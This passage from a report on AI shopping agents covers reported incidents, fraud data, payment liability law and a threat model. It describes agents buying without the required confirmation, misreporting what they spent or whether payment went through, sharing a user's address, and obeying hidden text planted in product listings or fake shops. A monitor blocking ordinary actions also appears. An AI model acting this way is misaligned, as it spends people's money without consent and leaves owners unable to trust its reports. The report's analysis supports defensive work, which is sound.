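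Louck says that PCAT reduces the attack success rate to zero for four of the five structural root causes. That applies only to attacks that pass through the gateway, and 14 of the 33 findings involve attacks that don't. For instance, PCAT can't detect a private key that uAgents stores unencrypted on disk, or make AP2's internal code check for revoked tokens. Some checks also depend on other systems. PCAT can't verify responses that registries don't sign, and without an identity lookup service it logs an unverified wallet address and lets it through.

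A gateway also adds software that can have its own flaws. Internal reviews of PCAT found and fixed more than ten bugs, including one that let a look-alike web address pass as a trusted one. Louck recommends an independent review before deployment. For a shop that controls its own code, fixing the token store is probably simpler and safer than relying on a gateway to catch every duplicate.

### Lessons from card counters and one-time numbers

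Agent payments can use nonces to reject repeats, much as card issuers use the transaction counter, but someone has to record which nonces have been used. In AP2, the credential provider is a sensible party to do this because it can refuse to release a payment token. If a customer uses several credential providers, the providers need a shared record, as they do for budgets.

The pre-play attack on chip cards shows why it also matters who chooses the one-time number (nonce). The criminal used each recorded cryptogram only once, so a record of past use wouldn't have caught the first fraudulent withdrawal. Likewise, a nonce that the agent chooses can reveal a second use of a mandate, but it doesn't show that the agent signed the mandate for the current request. The verifier should choose an unpredictable nonce and check that the same value comes back.

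Some x402 servers deliver content after verifying a payment but before it is final, a risk similar to that of approving card payments offline. In tests by Li and colleagues, up to 5.18% of such deliveries went unpaid even when the service that verified the payments was honest. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) also examines this gap between verification and settlement. A seller might accept the risk for a one-cent weather report but should wait until payment is final before shipping $140 boots.

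Card systems offer less guidance on simultaneous requests. A chip card is normally in one terminal at a time, and its counter goes up with every transaction. An agent provider can run many copies of an agent with the same mandate, and they can all try to pay within the same millisecond. The atomic check has to happen in the shared record, because counters kept separately by each copy could issue the same number or leave out what the other copies had spent.

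## Shopping agents in use and the fraud and mistakes reported

Most of the attacks on agent purchases described so far took place in sample code and simulations. There is less evidence from real use, and its quality varies a lot. Some of it is incidents that happened to real users, some is tests that researchers staged, and much of the rest is warnings, often from companies that sell protection. By early December 2026, nobody had published a measured total of losses from fraud or mistakes across a known set of agent purchases, which would be better evidence than any of these.

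### A dozen eggs for $31.43

The best-documented incident, which the AI Incident Database dates to 7 February 2025, involved no attacker. Geoffrey Fowler described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked through its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to grocery delivery services so that it could search, which also gave it access to the cards saved there.

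Operator found eggs for $5.99, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a credit card app sent an alert about a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43.

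OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told the newspaper that it was investigating why Operator "occasionally" didn't, which suggests that Fowler's case wasn't unique. It also promised to better detect cases where "the model should default to asking", so the safeguard seems to have depended at least partly on the model's own judgement. It would have been much safer to have ordinary software block the checkout until Fowler approved it.

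A $50 spending cap would have let the payment through. The credit card app's alert was accurate because it came from outside the agent, but it arrived after the purchase.

### Agent checkout since Operator

Operator was a preview for people who paid $200 a month. By late November 2026, Meta's Muse was placing 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network. Muse asks the user for final approval. Customers can also give an agent a virtual card with a spending cap.

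OpenAI's later ChatGPT Agent had a separate security monitor, which sometimes blocked legitimate actions. When the newsletter Understanding AI asked the agent to replace a faulty light bulb, the monitor blocked a visit to Amazon on the grounds that the user "never asked to buy" one. Too many false alarms could lead people to prefer agents with fewer checks.

The way most agents reach the checkout has changed less. In the week of 7 September 2026, 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages. By the week of 23 November, after Muse had arrived, the share was 80%. Muse and xAI's Grok fill in a shop's forms much as Operator did, so they can still misread a page or miss a fee.

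### Mistakes reported in 2026

A journalist at The Information used Meta's Muse agent to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the journalist's article, Muse reported that the payment had failed when it had gone through. When shown a screenshot of the charge, Muse gave a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one of them, which saved the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees.

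An agent that retries after a false report of failure would produce this result. Final approval might not prevent it, because a person who believes the first payment failed will probably approve the second. The hotel could prevent it by recognising that both requests were for the same guest and nights.

Sood (2026) reported another Muse incident in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Matt Robb had Muse handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. His screenshots showed that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared his home address and arranged a pickup without his realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already granted.

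The weakest evidence is a Reddit post reporting that OpenClaw, another AI agent, ordered 40 heads of garlic after buying one user's groceries without trouble for three months. Winstand, in *I read the 107-comment OpenClaw garlic thread*, attributes the order to a mix-up over units. If the story is accurate, the user may have been less likely to catch the mistake after three good months, since people tend to stop checking a system that works. A $300 monthly grocery budget probably wouldn't have stopped the order either.

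These incidents became public because the people affected were journalists or posted about them online. They show what can go wrong but not how often it does, and a shopper might never notice that an agent had paid slightly too much for eggs.

### An AI browser at a fake Walmart

In 2025, when AI browsers were new, the security company Guardio ran the best-known test of an agent at a fraudulent shop. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes how researchers created a fake Walmart shop, with realistic listings and a working checkout, by giving an AI website builder one prompt. They opened the shop in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch".

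Comet found the watch, put it in the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking for confirmation. According to Guardio, the site showed plenty of signs that it wasn't Walmart's, but Comet ignored them, apparently because checking the shop wasn't part of its task. Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about known dangerous sites, was active but didn't block the page.

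Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but didn't report how many. In some runs Comet refused because it detected something suspicious, and in others it asked the user to complete the checkout. The test shows that Comet could fail, but not how often. The task also began on the fake site, as if an advertisement or spam message had brought the shopper there, so it didn't test whether Comet would have chosen that shop by itself.

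In a second test, Guardio used a new ProtonMail address to send an email posing as a message from a Wells Fargo manager. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank, opened the link, and helped the user fill in the login form. A person reading the email might have noticed the sender's address, but Comet read it in the user's place. Its help also made the page seem more trustworthy.

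### How a fake shop exploits an agent

Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that criminals are adapting the methods marketers use to appear in search results, so that agents will choose fraudulent shops. In Visa's scenario, the shop looks legitimate, passes automated security checks and charges far below market prices. An agent buys with the customer's stored card, and the shop then uses the payment data for more purchases. Visa, which sells safeguards for agent payments, gives no count of agents deceived this way.

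Someone who sees $140 boots for $60 may suspect a scam, but an agent told to find the cheapest pair may rank the offer first. A fraudulent shop that targets agents also has less need to look convincing. It mainly needs text that matches the request, and it can include instructions that only the agent will read.

Many customers use the same agent, whereas human shoppers differ from one another, so a criminal can also open an account with the agent and revise a fake shop's page until the agent buys from it. Guardio later argued that an AI browser's running commentary on a page could help scammers make these revisions. The advantage is limited, since Comet behaved differently from one run to the next. An agent provider that identifies a fake shop can also block it for every customer at once, which is much harder to do with human shoppers.

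In Visa's scenario, a payment token limited to the fake shop would prevent the later purchases, and a mandate listing only shops the customer already trusted would also block the first. Comet instead typed in the saved card details, which a real criminal could have used to keep spending.

The actual case in Visa's article involved human victims. Visa found a network of fraudulent websites, each with an AI chatbot. The chatbots made the sites look more genuine and could pretend to offer customer support, which kept victims from contacting their banks for days or weeks. Fraudsters might not need to stall a customer who left the purchase to an agent, because that customer may not look at the order until the goods fail to arrive.

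### Criminals' own shopping agents

Criminals can also use shopping agents to spend stolen money. In 2025 Payments Dive quoted executives from a fraud-prevention firm and a consultancy who warned that a thief could put a stolen card on file with an agent and have it make many purchases quickly, take over an honest customer's agent, or run a fraudulent agent that imitates a legitimate one. The executives were describing what could happen and were not reporting actual cases.

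A thief could open an account with a well-known agent provider, add a stolen card and use the agent to buy easily resold goods from many shops. A conventional purchasing script has to be adjusted for each shop's checkout, but an agent can usually work out a new form by itself. Neither device data nor a signed request would distinguish the thief from the provider's honest customers.

The best place to stop this is probably where the thief adds the card. The issuer can ask for a one-time code, although Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* found that criminals were increasingly intercepting these codes, often for digital wallet fraud. The agent provider can also watch for accounts that add suspiciously many cards, such as twenty in an hour. Shops would miss this pattern if each received only one order.

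A thief who runs their own agent can give it the name of a trusted one. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that 16.7% of requests that appeared to come from ChatGPT's user-browsing agent were fake.

There is some evidence that criminals automate purchases, but not that they use shopping agents. Merchants surveyed by Deloitte reported automated attempts to buy with fraudulent cards and invented identities, but a simple script could have made them.

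### Warnings for the 2026 holiday season

RH-ISAC, an association through which retailers and hotels share threat information, made the most specific forecast for the holiday season. In *Familiar Fraud Tactics Expected to Arrive Through AI-Driven Traffic This Holiday Season* (2026), it predicted with "moderate confidence" that most of the risk from agentic commerce would come from existing kinds of fraud. It named account takeover, card theft from checkout pages, and card testing, in which criminals make payments to find out which stolen cards still work.

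This seems more plausible than a sudden wave of prompt injection, because old methods already work and agents still place few orders. RH-ISAC advised retailers to limit how often an account can add cards or attempt payments, and to log agent traffic separately. It also recommended showing every line item when a user approves an agent's purchase, which would have shown Fowler the $18.24 in fees and tip.

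*Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reported that scammers were using AI to copy real shops and that agents often couldn't tell the difference. In *Agentic fraud creeps into holidays* (Marek, 2026), an adviser at the fraud-prevention company BioCatch was concerned that merchants were adopting agent sales despite the potential for fraud, while many of BioCatch's client banks weren't ready for the technology. Visa completed its purchase of BioCatch on the day the interview appeared. A group of banks had warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, according to *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026).

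None of these warnings measures the season's losses. Early December was also too soon for a full count, because customers may not dispute a charge until they see their statement or an order doesn't arrive.

### The missing fraud rate

The number that would settle much of this is simple to define:

agent fraud rate = fraudulent agent purchases ÷ all agent purchases

Many published percentages look like this rate but measure something else. For example, American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reported a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium in which businesses put their average annual loss to AI-enabled criminals at $4.5 million. That includes attacks that have nothing to do with shopping agents. The percentages from Darwinium and others have similar problems:

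| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 25% rise in six months | Malicious transactions started by bots of any kind, with no starting number |
| American Banker | 40% of attacks | Attacks that Darwinium's survey classed as AI-assisted |
| Deloitte | 69% of merchants | Merchants that reported any AI-enabled fraud, which could include voice cloning |
| HUMAN Security | 16.7% of requests | Web requests with a false ChatGPT label, whether or not anyone bought anything |

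Agent purchases are hard to count because some agents look like ordinary customers, other bots falsely claim to be agents, and an EMVCo indicator for agent payments is still only a possibility. A fraud rate based on the orders a shop marks as agent orders could easily be too high or too low. Suppose a shop marks 40 orders this way and 2 are fraudulent, a rate of 5%. If agents actually placed 200 orders, the true rate would be 1% if the other 160 were honest, or 10% if 18 of them were fraudulent.

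The number of fraudulent purchases is also uncertain. A customer who receives the poor boots may complain about their quality without knowing that a hidden line of text steered the agent. If a fake shop copies the card number and a thief uses it elsewhere a week later, the bank will record an ordinary card theft at the second shop, with no mention of the agent.

Some companies may already have enough data for a partial answer. CMOtech reported that many businesses can't see how much of their volume involves agents or how much of that is fraudulent. It also reported that Forter now lets merchants compare their AI-related traffic and fraud exposure with patterns across its network. The holiday figures Forter has published cover agents' orders, spending and checkout routes. A fraud rate alongside them would be useful, even if it covered only the agents Forter can recognise.

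A serious fraud problem among agent purchases could go unnoticed in overall fraud figures. The payment processor Adyen found that total fraud losses fell by 20% in 2025, according to American Banker, but agents placed too few orders that year to affect the total much. Even at Huxiu's later estimate that agents make 0.4% of transactions, a 5% fraud rate among their orders would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

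## Disputed purchases and who bears the loss

When an agent's purchase goes wrong, the customer, the issuer, the merchant or the agent provider bears the loss, depending largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. An issuer generally has to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, while a customer who authorised a bad purchase usually has to seek a remedy from the seller. Lawmakers made this distinction for people who pay for themselves or lend a card to someone they know.

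### Who has a reason to prevent the loss

Liability belongs in a threat model because a company that bears a loss has a reason to prevent it. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.

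A payment system is safer if whoever can stop an attack also pays when it succeeds, because they have a stronger reason to prevent it. Shopping agents weaken that link. The agent provider chooses the model, decides which purchases need approval and keeps the logs, but the card networks' loss-sharing rules cover issuers and acquirers. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT's agents pay with a saved card. Its terms say OpenAI "does not assume any liability" for the purchases, according to *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), an article by the British web agency Digital Royalty. OpenAI still has some reason to prevent bad purchases, because it has a reputation to protect and a court might not uphold the disclaimer in every case.

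### Regulation E and the borrowed debit card

Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards in the United States, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The consumer's carelessness doesn't raise that limit, and the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

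As an exception, when a consumer gives someone else access to their account, that person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are. Under the regulation's official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the permission they were given. If a consumer lends a debit card to a brother for $20 of groceries and he spends $400, the bank owes nothing.

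It's unclear whether this exception covers AI agents. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* points out that it applies to a "person", and that an agent's status as one is unsettled. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software doesn't qualify, but the company that runs it does. A court could decide that the customer gave access to the agent provider and is liable for whatever its agent buys. It could also treat the agent as the customer's tool, like a web browser, which would mean that the customer made the payment and still bears the loss.

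If a seller's hidden text caused the purchase, the customer could argue that the seller initiated the payment. That argument would be hard to win, because the seller never had the card and didn't send the order. The Consumer Bankers Association concluded from a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to agentic payments. Financial services lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

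### Regulation Z and apparent authority

Regulation Z, which covers American credit cards, also limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 and makes the issuer prove authorisation. But it defines authorisation more broadly, so a payment is unauthorised only if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit.

Actual authority is the permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what the task reasonably requires, so permission to buy a tent probably includes permission to pay for shipping. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads a merchant to reasonably believe that the user has permission. Regulation Z leaves the details to state and other law.

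A federal appeals court applied this idea in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company had let the chief pilot of its leased jet use a fuel card for some flights, and the pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The company had to pay because it had given the pilot the card and the fuel sellers had no reason to know about the restriction.

A shopping agent with a $300 limit known only to the customer and the provider is in much the same position as the pilot. If it spends $400, the shop sees a valid card and an ordinary order. But if the shop can read the limit in a payment token, it can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $400. Showing the shop the limit could therefore help the customer legally as well as technically, though it would reduce privacy.

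Credit cards also give customers some protection when a payment was authorised. A customer can dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They can also hold the issuer responsible for problems with the purchase, up to the amount they still owe on it, though usually only if it cost more than $50 and took place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. Regulation E has no equivalent protection for problems with the goods, so a credit card is the safer choice for an agent.

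### Consent under EU law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. If the payer denies having consented, a record of the card being used correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove that they did. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities.

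The payer can lose up to €50 if a thief used a lost or stolen card, and the whole amount if the payer was grossly negligent. But if the issuer didn't require strong customer authentication, the payer loses nothing from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This gives issuers a reason to challenge agents' purchases even when customers and merchants would prefer an uninterrupted checkout.

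A payment can be authenticated without the customer having consented to it. Suppose an agent fetches a one-time code from the customer's inbox and completes a purchase the customer never wanted. The bank's log shows successful authentication, but the customer can still deny having consented. The bank could reply that the customer agreed to let the agent act, or that giving it access to the codes was gross negligence, but the directive doesn't settle either point for AI agents.

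It also lets payers claim refunds for some payments they did authorise. If the payer agreed to a payment through the merchant without knowing the exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to claim a refund. This might help a customer who gave an agent loose instructions, but it would do little for one who set a maximum of €400 and was charged €400.

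The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation that is due to replace these rules, but the directive continued to apply through 2026. Under the agreement, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters counts as unauthorised, and banks must refund customers deceived by criminals posing as the bank. A seller who plants text to influence an agent's choice doesn't pose as the bank, and acts before there is any payment to alter. The new rules may therefore treat this attack the same way as the current ones.

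### Which chargeback category fits

The networks' chargeback rules are separate from the law, and an issuer often uses them to recover money it has refunded. Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes, which include goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. If an agent buys the wrong item by mistake, the dispute fits none of these categories well, because nobody stole the card, the amount is correct and the goods are as described.

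Agents also make the evidence that merchants use against false fraud claims less reliable. Under rules that Visa introduced in 2023, a merchant can defeat some claims by showing two earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card that share at least two details with the disputed one, including either the IP address or the device. If a customer switches from a laptop to an agent's hosted browser, their new purchases may no longer match their earlier ones. A thief who takes over the customer's agent account could make purchases that match earlier ones on both the agent provider's IP address and the customer's login at the shop.

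The networks' work on agent disputes in 2026 has focused on recording what the customer permitted, with efforts such as Verifiable Intent and EMVCo's proposed Intent Services. Without such a record, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

### Four disputes over a $400 tent

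Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a two-person winter tent for no more than $400 and doesn't ask to approve the order. The agent's account later shows a $400 purchase, and the customer disputes it. The likely result depends on what happened:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeyed planted text | The customer, unless the seller's deception can be proved | Unsettled |
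| The agent misread the request | The customer, less anything recovered by returning the tent | Fairly clear in the US, less so in the EU |
| An attacker compromised the agent provider | The issuer or the merchant | Mostly settled |
| The customer falsely blames the agent | The customer, if the issuer or merchant has good evidence | The law is clear, but the facts are hard to prove |

**The agent obeyed planted text.** The customer asked for a winter tent. The visible listing accurately describes a summer tent, but hidden text misleads the agent into treating it as a match. With a debit card, the exception for people given access probably defeats the customer's claim. With a credit card, the customer has a better argument, because the agent lacked actual authority to buy a summer tent and a seller who manipulated the agent can't reasonably claim to have believed it had that authority. The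 argument is weaker if a marketplace took the payment without knowing about the hidden text. The issuer could also argue that the customer benefited from the purchase, at least until the customer tries to return the tent.

A chargeback for misdescribed goods would also be hard to win, because the tent matches its visible description. The customer would have to show that the hidden line was part of the offer, and the seller can delete that line before anyone investigates. The only remaining copy may then be in the agent provider's logs.

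**The agent misread the request.** Here the agent overlooks the word "winter" in the customer's instructions. The shop listed the tent honestly and had no reason to doubt the order, so American payment law offers the customer little, and the shop's return policy matters more. In the EU, the customer could argue that they never consented to buy a summer tent, but the bank would answer that they consented to a payment of up to €400. EU consumer law offers an easier remedy, since it lets customers cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The loss may then be only the cost of returning the tent.

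Suppose an attacker breaks into the agent provider's systems and orders a tent to another address. This is theft, even though the provider's software placed the order. The customer didn't give the attacker access and got nothing from the purchase, so American and EU law would normally require the issuer to refund most or all of the money. An EU bank might still argue that the customer was grossly negligent in handing over a password.

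The issuer can then file a fraud chargeback, unless an earlier authentication protects the merchant. The merchant could lose both the tent and the $400, even though the break-in happened at the agent provider. To recover the money from the provider, the merchant or issuer would need a contract with it or a successful lawsuit.

**The customer falsely blames the agent.** The customer wanted the tent, took it camping and then told the bank that the agent had bought it without being asked. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* warns that customers can exploit uncertainty about whether they authorised a purchase, because a payment firm may have to refund them if it can't show that they did. Customers could also use agents to repeat the purchase, complaint and refund at many shops.

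This lie should work less well in the US, where giving the agent access can itself make the customer liable. A dishonest customer who knew this would instead claim that a stranger had taken over the agent account. Proof of delivery to the customer's home would then help, because a payment that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorised under either US regulation. Hogan Lovells advises retailers to keep such proof, along with records of where the order came from and how someone confirmed it.

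### Banks' new terms for outside agents

American banks have begun to state in their customer agreements who is responsible for what an AI agent does. In November 2026, Citi added a section on customers who give their login to an outside AI agent. According to Digital Royalty, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the login later leaks to other people. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens warned its customers by email. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had taken a similar position in October. Digital Royalty also found no mention of outside agents in the terms of nine British banks and accounts.

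Citi's section covers bank logins, so it doesn't clearly apply to an agent that pays with a card token and never sees the login. It also excludes Citi's own agents. Its treatment of leaked logins looks hard to reconcile with Regulation E, because the customer didn't give access to a thief who steals the login from an agent provider. The statute behind Regulation E also prevents consumers from signing away the rights it gives them.

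California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift AI agent losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The banks have a reasonable concern, since they can't inspect or control an outside agent. But if the terms stand, banks will have less reason to build controls that could detect a hijacked agent.

### What the six banks and others want

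Two months before Citi's change, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank of New Zealand and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published a joint report on shopping agents. The banks wanted to enable agentic commerce but thought it was advancing faster than standards and consumer protections, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Express Tribune. They worried that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

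The banks planned to propose that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and explain more about how agents make decisions. They also wanted safeguards for customer data and systems that work with one another so that consumers and merchants can choose between them. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also called for an auditable record of the customer's request, the authority granted, and what happened before and after payment.

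These proposals would help customers, but would also help banks defend disputes and keep their place in a market that technology companies are entering. According to the report, customers were "not sure whether they will be protected". A month later, Bank of America and other banks were telling customers that they were responsible for an outside agent's actions.

The card networks want customers and merchants to trust agents enough to use them. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* argues that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold", and that weak trust could slow adoption. It proposes better records and controls, which Mastercard supplies. These would make disputes easier to decide, but wouldn't by themselves make the agent provider pay for the loss.

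Merchants mainly want to know which orders they can safely accept. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed to act, and the report calls liability unresolved. According to NatWest's *Agentic payments*, merchants worry about losing direct contact with customers and paying new intermediaries. A merchant that pays an intermediary and still bears the losses from that intermediary's mistakes would have good reason to block agents.

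Consumer advocates usually want payment companies to bear more of the loss. In the United States, the National Consumer Law Center has long argued that Regulation E should protect people whom criminals trick into sending money, because banks can detect and absorb the losses better than individuals can. The same reasoning would support refunds when a criminal tricks a customer's agent. The usual objection is that easy refunds make customers less careful and invite false claims, although a customer can't do much to make a language model more resistant to hidden text.

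Agent providers are often better placed to do that. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, asked regulators to consider the responsibility of technology companies as well as how existing liability rules apply to agents. Participants at Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) said nobody can sensibly assign responsibility until it's clear what the regulated service is and which company provides it.

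### What a signed mandate can prove

A mandate is most useful when a customer falsely claims that the agent bought a tent without being asked. That claim is much harder to believe if the customer's own wallet signed an approval for that tent at $400. A signature from the agent provider is weaker evidence because it depends on the provider's honesty and the security of its key.

A mandate can also show that an order broke the customer's limits. If the customer signed a mandate with a $300 maximum and the credential provider released $400, the records show which company failed to check the limit. That evidence could support a claim against that company, although the customer's rights against the bank might not change.

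When an agent obeys planted text, the mandate may hurt the customer's case. It proves that the customer allowed up to $400 for a tent and that the purchase stayed within the limit, but it doesn't record the planted text that led to the choice. It also doesn't show whether the customer understood the approval screen. If the agent misread "winter tent" when drafting the limits, the signed mandate contains the mistake, and the original request exists only in the chat.

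The six banks' audit trail could fill some of these gaps if it included the customer's original words and the pages the agent read. But the agent provider would hold most of this evidence and might itself be at fault. The provider could send the issuer a hash of each log at the time of purchase, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the customer's conversation. The hash wouldn't show that the log was complete, and it wouldn't help if the provider deleted the log or refused to produce it.

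## A revised threat model of assets, adversaries and attack surfaces

When an AI agent makes a card payment, most assumptions about the data still hold, but many about the buyer fail. A revised threat model has to replace only those that fail.

### Which assumptions survive

| Case | Old assumption | With an agent | What must replace or support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards | Whoever uses the card's key is holding the card and has seen the amount | Fails, although the cryptogram still protects the data | A trusted surface that shows the principal the order or its limits |
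| 3-D Secure | The person at the device is the cardholder and chose the purchase | Holds only if the cardholder answers a challenge that the agent can't answer | Approval in the bank's app, ideally showing the item |
| PCI DSS | Protecting card data prevents most misuse of the card | Holds for theft but not for manipulated purchases | Spending limits, and a clear duty on agent providers that hold card numbers |
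| Agent tokens and signed requests | A limited token or a recognised visitor is safe to accept | Holds for each token's limit and the agent's identity, but not for the customer's permission | A running total across tokens, and proof of permission |
| Signed mandates | A signature shows what the signer wanted | Holds only for the limits the mandate can express | Limits taken from the customer's own request and checked by ordinary code |
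| Whisper attacks | Product text can persuade a buyer but can't operate the checkout | Fails | Checks that work even when the model believes the seller |
| Protocol flaws | Each approval reaches the shop once, and requests arrive one at a time | Fails | A shared record with atomic updates |
| Agents in use | The buyer notices a fake shop or a wrong total before paying | Often fails | Software that blocks the checkout until the customer approves |
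| Disputed purchases | The person who authorised the payment also chose the goods | Fails | Records of the request and of what the agent read, and some liability for the agent provider |

Many of the demonstrated attacks succeeded while the agent was still deciding what to buy, and none broke a cipher or forged a signature. The threat model therefore has to cover the inputs to that decision as well as the payment that follows.

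### Seven assets

- The principal's intent is what the customer wants, including things they never thought to say. An agent that buys the wrong boots damages it even if the order is within every limit.
- Spending authority is the power to charge the customer's account. An attacker can abuse it without ever seeing the card number.
- Credentials include card numbers, payment tokens, passwords and signing keys.
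- Agent identity lets a shop or an issuer tell which provider's agent it is dealing with.
- The content the model reads includes product pages, tool results and the agent's own memory. Most of it is public, so its accuracy matters more than its secrecy.
- Evidence consists of the mandates, receipts and logs that show what happened.
- Privacy covers what the customer buys, where they buy it and how much they would have paid.

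Intent is the hardest of these to protect because no system holds a complete copy of it. A mandate records only the parts that someone expressed as limits. Protecting one asset can expose another. For example, a log of every page the agent read is good evidence in a dispute, but it reveals a lot about the customer.

Other threat models cover different assets. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), which studies the authorisation of agents' payments, lists the authorisation systems, customers' accounts, transaction integrity, the rules on delegated spending, and agents' credentials. It understandably omits the customer's intent, since an issuer rarely knows what the customer wanted. But a system that protected every listed asset could still approve the purchase of the poor boots.

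*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2026), a general survey of attacks on AI agents, adds the machine that runs the agent, the cost of its computing, and availability to the assets to protect. In agent payments, availability matters most for the services that check limits, such as a shared record of spending.

### Adversaries by capability

One company can play several parts in a purchase. A marketplace, for example, might write product text, run a stock-checking tool and operate its own shopping agent. It therefore makes more sense to list adversaries by what they can do than by who they are:

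| Adversary | Capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Author of text | Writes listings, reviews or advertisements that the model reads | Claims that the cheaper boots are discontinued |
| Merchant | Also sets prices, signs the checkout and checks the item limits | Accepts an order that breaks the customer's item limit |
| Tool supplier | Sees the agent's requests to a tool and writes the replies | Returns a false price range that seems to justify a higher limit |
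| Agent provider | Chooses the model and the approval rules, keeps the logs, and may hold signing keys | Drops a confirmation step, or favours sellers that pay it |
| Network attacker | Reads, changes, delays or redirects messages | Sends the agent to a look-alike server |
| Insider | Reads secrets or changes code at one of the companies involved | Copies an agent's secret from a log |
| Dishonest customer or card thief | Controls an agent and what it reports | Denies a real purchase, or reports a false risk score |
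| No adversary | The agent makes a mistake | Books the same hotel stay twice |

When Louck tested the CoralOS server, a secret that gave full access to an agent's session appeared in the logs within 138 milliseconds of the session's creation, so an insider who could read the logs would need very little time to get it. Louck's threat model counts people who can read server logs as network adversaries, but "insider" seems a better description because operations staff and monitoring companies usually get that access through their jobs.

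Adversaries can also combine their capabilities. A merchant that controls a tool can lie in its listing and then confirm the lie when the agent uses the tool to check.

The threat model should include an agent's mistakes as well as attacks, because some defences against attackers don't prevent them. A filter for hidden instructions wouldn't have stopped an agent from buying eggs for $31.43. Spending limits and final approval are more useful because they work the same way whether the agent is mistaken or manipulated.

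### Surfaces from the consent screen to the issuer

An attack surface is a place where an adversary can affect the purchase. For an agent's card payment, the surfaces run roughly in this order:

1. The consent screen, where a false display can get a genuine signature for the wrong order.
2. The agent's context, which contains the request, the product pages and anything the agent remembers.
3. The tools the agent calls, and the servers that run them.
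4. The directories where the agent finds shops and learns which protocols they support.
5. The shop's checkout, including the basket, the price and the record of used tokens.
6. The credential provider, which decides whether to release a payment token.
7. The connections between these systems.
8. The payment processor, which may decide whether to ask for a 3-D Secure challenge.
9. The acquirer and the card network, which pass on the payment and enforce the token's limits.
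10. The issuer, which authenticates the customer and approves or declines.
11. The logs, receipts and dispute records.

A hidden line in a product description enters at the second surface, but the money leaves at the tenth.

### The AP2 analysis and its 48 threats

Aviv and colleagues published a systematic threat model of AP2 version 0.2 in August 2026. Their model has four actors: the user, the merchant, the developer or operator, and the external attacker. Its eleven attack surfaces cover AP2's roles and directories, the channels between agents and tools, and the data that agents use. The model stops at the payment processor because AP2 doesn't define what card networks and issuers do.

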